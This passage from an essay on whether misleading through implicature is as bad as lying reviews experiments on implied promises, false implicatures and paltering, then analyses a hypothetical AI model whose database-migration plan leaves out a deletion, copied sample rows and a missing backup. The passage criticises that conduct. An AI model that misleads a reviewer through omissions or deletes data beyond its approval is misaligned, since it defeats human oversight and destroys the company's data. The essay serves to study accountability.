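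These figures leave out people who didn't agree that the second colleague *meant* that the projector had gone. In the first experiment, only 41 of the 104 people agreed. The advantage of implying something remained among those who had understood the message, so it can't be explained only by some hearers missing it. But the participants had to choose between two colleagues who were both wrong, so the results don't show how much trust the colleague who implied it lost. The stories also left it unclear whether the colleagues were lying or mistaken.

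Speakers got no such advantage from information they *presupposed*, or took for granted. For example, "It was Louis who removed the projector" takes for granted that somebody removed it. Of 39 people choosing between a colleague who presupposed the false information and one who implied it, 77% trusted the one who implied it. Mazzarella and colleagues found no reliable difference between presupposing something and saying it outright. The line "If the tests fail a week later, switch back to the old database" takes for granted that the old database will still exist. If people judge plans as they judged these colleagues, they will hold an author to that line about as firmly as to "I will keep the old database".

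Bonalumi and colleagues asked instead whether it matters how much the hearer relies on what a speaker conveys. They ran three studies of broken promises, with 255, 294 and 310 people. In one story, Thomas invites James to a lunch to which everybody must bring food. James says, "Sure, I'll be there!" and turns up with nothing. In a second version, James also says that he will bring some food. In a third, he says so, but Thomas has made clear that there will be food for everyone anyway. Each participant read one version and rated whether James owed an apology, whether they would rely on him in future, and whether he had failed to live up to his promise.

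In all three studies, people's willingness to rely on the speaker again did not differ significantly between explicit and implied promises. In most of the stories, people forgave the speaker more readily when the hearer hadn't needed the promise kept. But explicitness did affect some other ratings. People in the second study were somewhat more likely to say that the speaker had broken a promise if he had made it explicitly (p = 0.046). In a story from the third study, a man says he will fetch either "two umbrellas" or "something", and returns with one umbrella. People thought he owed more of an apology if he had said "two umbrellas".

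The two groups seem to disagree about trust, but their methods may explain part of the difference. Mazzarella and colleagues made people choose between two speakers, which can reveal a slight preference. Bonalumi and colleagues showed each person only one speaker, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that there was none. A plan is more like the promises in Bonalumi and colleagues' study than like a guess about a projector, because its author describes what it will do and knows that the reviewer will act on it. Perhaps an author who misleads indirectly loses slightly less trust, but the difference shrinks when the reader is visibly relying on the message.

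### Whether a false implicature is a lie

On the usual definition, a liar asserts something he believes is false, intending to deceive. The linguist Jörg Meibauer argues that a deliberately false implicature is also a lie, because the speaker intends the hearer to infer it. The philosopher Jennifer Saul limits lying to what a speaker says and calls deliberately false implicatures misleading.

Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, asked 60 people to rate short dialogues from 1, "definitely not a lie", to 7, "definitely a lie". In one, Alex says that Sarah picked up a hammer and broke a statue. She did both, but she broke the statue by kicking it over. True statements with false implicatures averaged 3.01, compared with 1.41 for true statements with true implicatures and 6.18 for plain lies. People treated only three of the fourteen false implicatures they analysed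 as lies, and Weissman and Terkourafi question whether those three are really implicatures.

Later research suggests the opposite. In one experiment, 400 people judged fourteen deceptive implicatures and rated ten as lies. They were more inclined to call an implicature a lie when they thought the speaker had committed himself to the implied message. Weissman and Terkourafi used a single dialogue for each type of implicature, and only 20 people saw each version, so the choice of stories may account for much of the disagreement. Either way, an author can't safely assume that people will regard a literally true plan as honest.

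The answer also depends on where exhaustive readings come from. If a silent "only" can be part of the sentence, as the grammatical account holds, the plan has one reading on which it is false, and an author who intended that reading lied. But Saul counts material supplied by the context as part of what someone says only if the sentence couldn't be true or false without it. "The assistant will copy, compare, repoint and test" can be true or false without "only", so by her criterion the assistant merely misled. Andreas Stokke distinguishes lying from misleading by the question under discussion, so the same sentence can be a lie in answer to one question and misleading in answer to another.

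Ordinary readers don't strictly separate what is said from what is implied. In a study by Or, Ariel and Peleg, people quite often judged a literally true statement to be untrue if it had a false implicature. Weissman and Terkourafi describe an experiment by Ryan Doran and colleagues in which people who took on the point of view of a very literal-minded character still called 15% to 63% of such statements false, depending on the type of implicature.

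Even on the grammatical account, the assistant can reply that it meant the sentence without the "only". The reviewer would still have to ask whether she had good reason to read it with the "only" and whether the assistant knew that she would. The theory matters in practice mainly where a rule punishes false statements but not misleading ones, as perjury law does.

### How misleading looks from each side

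*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) compared people who palter, meaning they mislead with true statements, with the people they mislead. In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Half could either tell the truth or lie. The other half could either tell the truth or palter by replying that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble in a hard frost. Telling the truth gave a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus, paltering 60% and lying 80%. Although lying paid better, only 55% of those who could lie did so, while 71% of those who could palter did. Participants rated paltering 4.05 and lying 2.12 on a seven-point scale of how ethical each was.

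People who are misled this way judge it more harshly. In the next experiment, 80 students tried to sell a piece of land to a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When a student asked about the plan, the buyer admitted it, said it was residential, or replied with a true statement such as "We have only ever developed residential property before." The students later learned the truth.

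| The buyer's answer | Lowest price the seller would accept | Buyer's honesty after disclosure, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Misleading but true | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The true statement about residential property cost the sellers almost as much as the lie. Once they learned the truth, they judged the palterer nearly as harshly as the liar. Rogers and colleagues found no significant difference between their honesty ratings, though with so few students they could easily have missed a small one. In a later online version with 155 people, sellers again trusted the palterer slightly more than the liar, but the difference could again have been chance. In both experiments, sellers judged the palterer and the liar more harshly than the buyer who told the truth.

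In further experiments in the same paper, palterers thought their behaviour was more moral than their counterparts did. People also judged a palter more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered it.

The paper also reports a survey of 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations. The survey warrants extra caution because one of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has since faced accusations, which she denies, of falsifying data in other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect the survey data but not the data for any of the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

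These results mean that a plan author's sense of having been honest poorly predicts whether the reviewer will see it as honest. They also give the reviewer another reason to ask, "What will happen to the old database?" If the assistant answers only that the application will be using the new server by then, its conduct will be much harder to defend later.

### Is misleading morally better than lying?

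Many people feel that it is, and one respectable argument for their view is that the hearer shares responsibility for a conclusion she drew herself. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) report wide agreement that speakers are more responsible for what they say than for what they imply, and some theorists explain this by the fact that the hearer has to infer what is implied. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker holds that a speaker takes on full and undeniable responsibility only for what she states.

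A better argument, I think it fair to say, concerns what the hearer can do about it.

Direct questions can protect a reviewer from an author who will mislead but never lie, because the author must either answer truthfully or visibly dodge, but they are useless against an author who lies.

Saul, the best-known sceptic, argues in her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* that misleading is not in general morally better than lying. In her example, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in it, he truthfully says that he didn't, rather than lying that the meal is safe for her. Hardly anyone would think better of him for avoiding the lie. Saul does allow that a person's preference for misleading over lying can sometimes reflect well on their character.

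Her example also weakens the argument from shared responsibility. Frieda inferred that the meal was safe, and a more suspicious guest might have asked about the oil, but that doesn't make what George did any less wrong. The example does less damage to the argument about direct questions, because that argument concerns an author's general policy rather than a single act. A reviewer has reason to prefer authors who never lie, but that policy only protects her against dangers she thinks to ask about, and it doesn't help her once the database is gone.

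### Six questions about responsibility

The arguments and experiments above suggest six questions for deciding whether an author is responsible for a reader's inference. Nobody has tested the questions as a set, and the evidence for them comes from cases involving projectors, lunches and land sales.

1. Was the inference reasonable, given the question that the plan answered? If a careful reader wouldn't have drawn it, the plan was not misleading.
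2. Did the author know about the step? An author can't conceal what it doesn't know, though it may be at fault for not finding out.
3. Could the author foresee how the reader would take its silence? It needn't have wanted her to take it that way.
4. Did the step matter? Bonalumi and colleagues' results suggest looking at what the reader was relying on, and not only at the size of the possible loss.
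5. Would mentioning it have been cheap? A line in a plan nearly always is, but disclosing a colleague's confidential data might not be.
6. Did the author's role include a duty to volunteer it? A surgeon has to mention risks that a patient doesn't ask about, while a stranger selling a chair has no duty to say that it is cheaper elsewhere.

The answers don't add up to a score. An author that knew of a serious step, foresaw the misunderstanding and could have prevented it by adding one line is responsible even if nobody had told it to list such steps. A duty to list them matters most when the reader has inferred nothing, because then the complaint is that the author left her uninformed.

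### The four omissions

Suppose that the reviewer had asked "What will you do to this database?" and that the assistant knew everything it was going to do.

| | Network connection | Deletion | Sample rows | No backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable inference? | Yes, and correct | Yes | She made none | Yes, where backups are usual |
| Did the author know? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could it foresee her reading? | Yes | Yes | It could foresee that she might not think of it | Only if it knew the company's habits |
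| Did it matter? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was mention cheap? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to volunteer? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it knew that she expected one |
| Result | Nothing to answer for | Responsible for her false belief | Responsible for not telling her | Depends on what it knew about the company |

The assistant could object that its list covered only how to get the application running on the new server. The reviewer would then have had less reason to conclude that the database would survive. But her approval would also have been narrower and wouldn't have covered deleting anything, so the assistant couldn't use it to justify the deletion. If the list was meant to be complete, it misled her. The network connection doesn't raise this problem because the assistant couldn't have copied the tables without one.

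The sample rows are harder to judge. The reviewer never formed a belief about them, so the research on implicatures doesn't apply. But an approval is meant to let the reviewer refuse steps she would object to, and she can't refuse a step she has never heard of. So an author that asks for approval has some duty to mention what a reasonable reviewer might refuse, whether or not its silence implies anything. People often regard passive silence as less serious than active deception, and they may be right in casual conversation, where nobody is being asked to approve a plan.

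Reasonable people could disagree about the backup, which wasn't among the steps the assistant listed. If the assistant had read a company guide that requires a backup before every migration, it should have realized she would expect one. If it couldn't have known, the misunderstanding is nobody's fault, and the company should write its expectations down.

### An ignorant author and a careless reviewer

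Now suppose that the scheduled job on the old server deleted the database, not the assistant, and that the assistant had never looked at the jobs. The assistant concealed nothing and its denial is sincere, but it may have been negligent. With the invented figures used earlier, one old server in ten has such a job and rebuilding the database takes 300 hours, so not looking leads to an average of 30 hours of rebuilding, while reading the list of jobs might take ten minutes.

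The assistant's responsibility also depends on what it told the reviewer about its knowledge. If it wrote "I have not read the scheduled jobs", the reviewer chose to go ahead knowing about the gap. If it wrote "Nothing else will happen on either server", it is responsible for that claim despite its ignorance, because it had no grounds for it.

The reviewer can be at fault too. Suppose she approved forty plans in a morning and never read this one. The assistant's omission didn't mislead her, because she never saw the plan. But the assistant still wrote a plan that would have misled a careful reader, and it couldn't have known she wouldn't read it. Her carelessness makes her responsible too, but it doesn't reduce the assistant's responsibility. People who emphasize the hearer's role in an inference might reply that the two should split the blame, and a company may have to split it for practical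 purposes, such as deciding which team pays for the repair.

If the plan did list the deletion and she skipped the line, she is mostly responsible. That changes if the deletion was line 212 of 300, between two trivial steps. An author that expects the reader to skip a line hasn't really mentioned the step, just as Sarah didn't really withdraw her demand on the train.

### When the author is an AI system

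A company can decide that an AI system's plan was misleading without deciding whether the system intended anything. It needs to know only what the plan said, what a careful reviewer would have concluded, and what happened. A badly placed road sign can mislead drivers in the same sense. Blame, however, usually presupposes someone who understood what they were doing and could have done otherwise.

Some people hold that today's AI systems can't meet that condition, so any blame must fall on humans. On that view, the six questions apply to each group of people involved. Developers may be responsible if they rewarded a system for getting its plans approved and had evidence that such training encourages misleading omissions. The company that deploys the system may be responsible if it told the assistant to keep every plan under five lines, or gave it permission to delete databases when it only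 needed to copy them. The reviewer may be responsible if she ignored a warning.

Others doubt that someone is always to blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a *responsibility gap*, because nobody can control or predict their behaviour well enough to deserve blame for it. A developer may never have heard of this company's old server, and the company may have had no reason to expect a deletion. Critics reply that people choose to use unpredictable systems and can be held responsible for that choice. This reply is persuasive when the risk was known and a read-only account would have removed it, but less so when nobody had seen the system behave this way before.

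We also risk blaming whoever was nearest to the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A reviewer who has forty plans to check, a few minutes for each and no access to the migration script could easily become one. Her signature shows that she approved the plan, but not that she had a fair chance to find what was missing.

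A third view is that an AI system can be accountable in a limited sense, if people respond to what it did by changing how much they rely on it. Participants in Mazzarella and colleagues' experiments gave different answers to separate questions about whom to punish and whom to trust. A company can likewise withdraw an assistant's permission to delete databases as soon as it finds the omission, before it has settled whose fault it was.

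The company can avoid much of that argument by assigning the duties before the work starts. It could require authors to list every deletion and every transfer of customer data, make one team responsible for the assistant's permissions, and limit how many plans a reviewer handles in a day. Under the first rule, an assistant can't defend itself by saying it never claimed to have listed everything.
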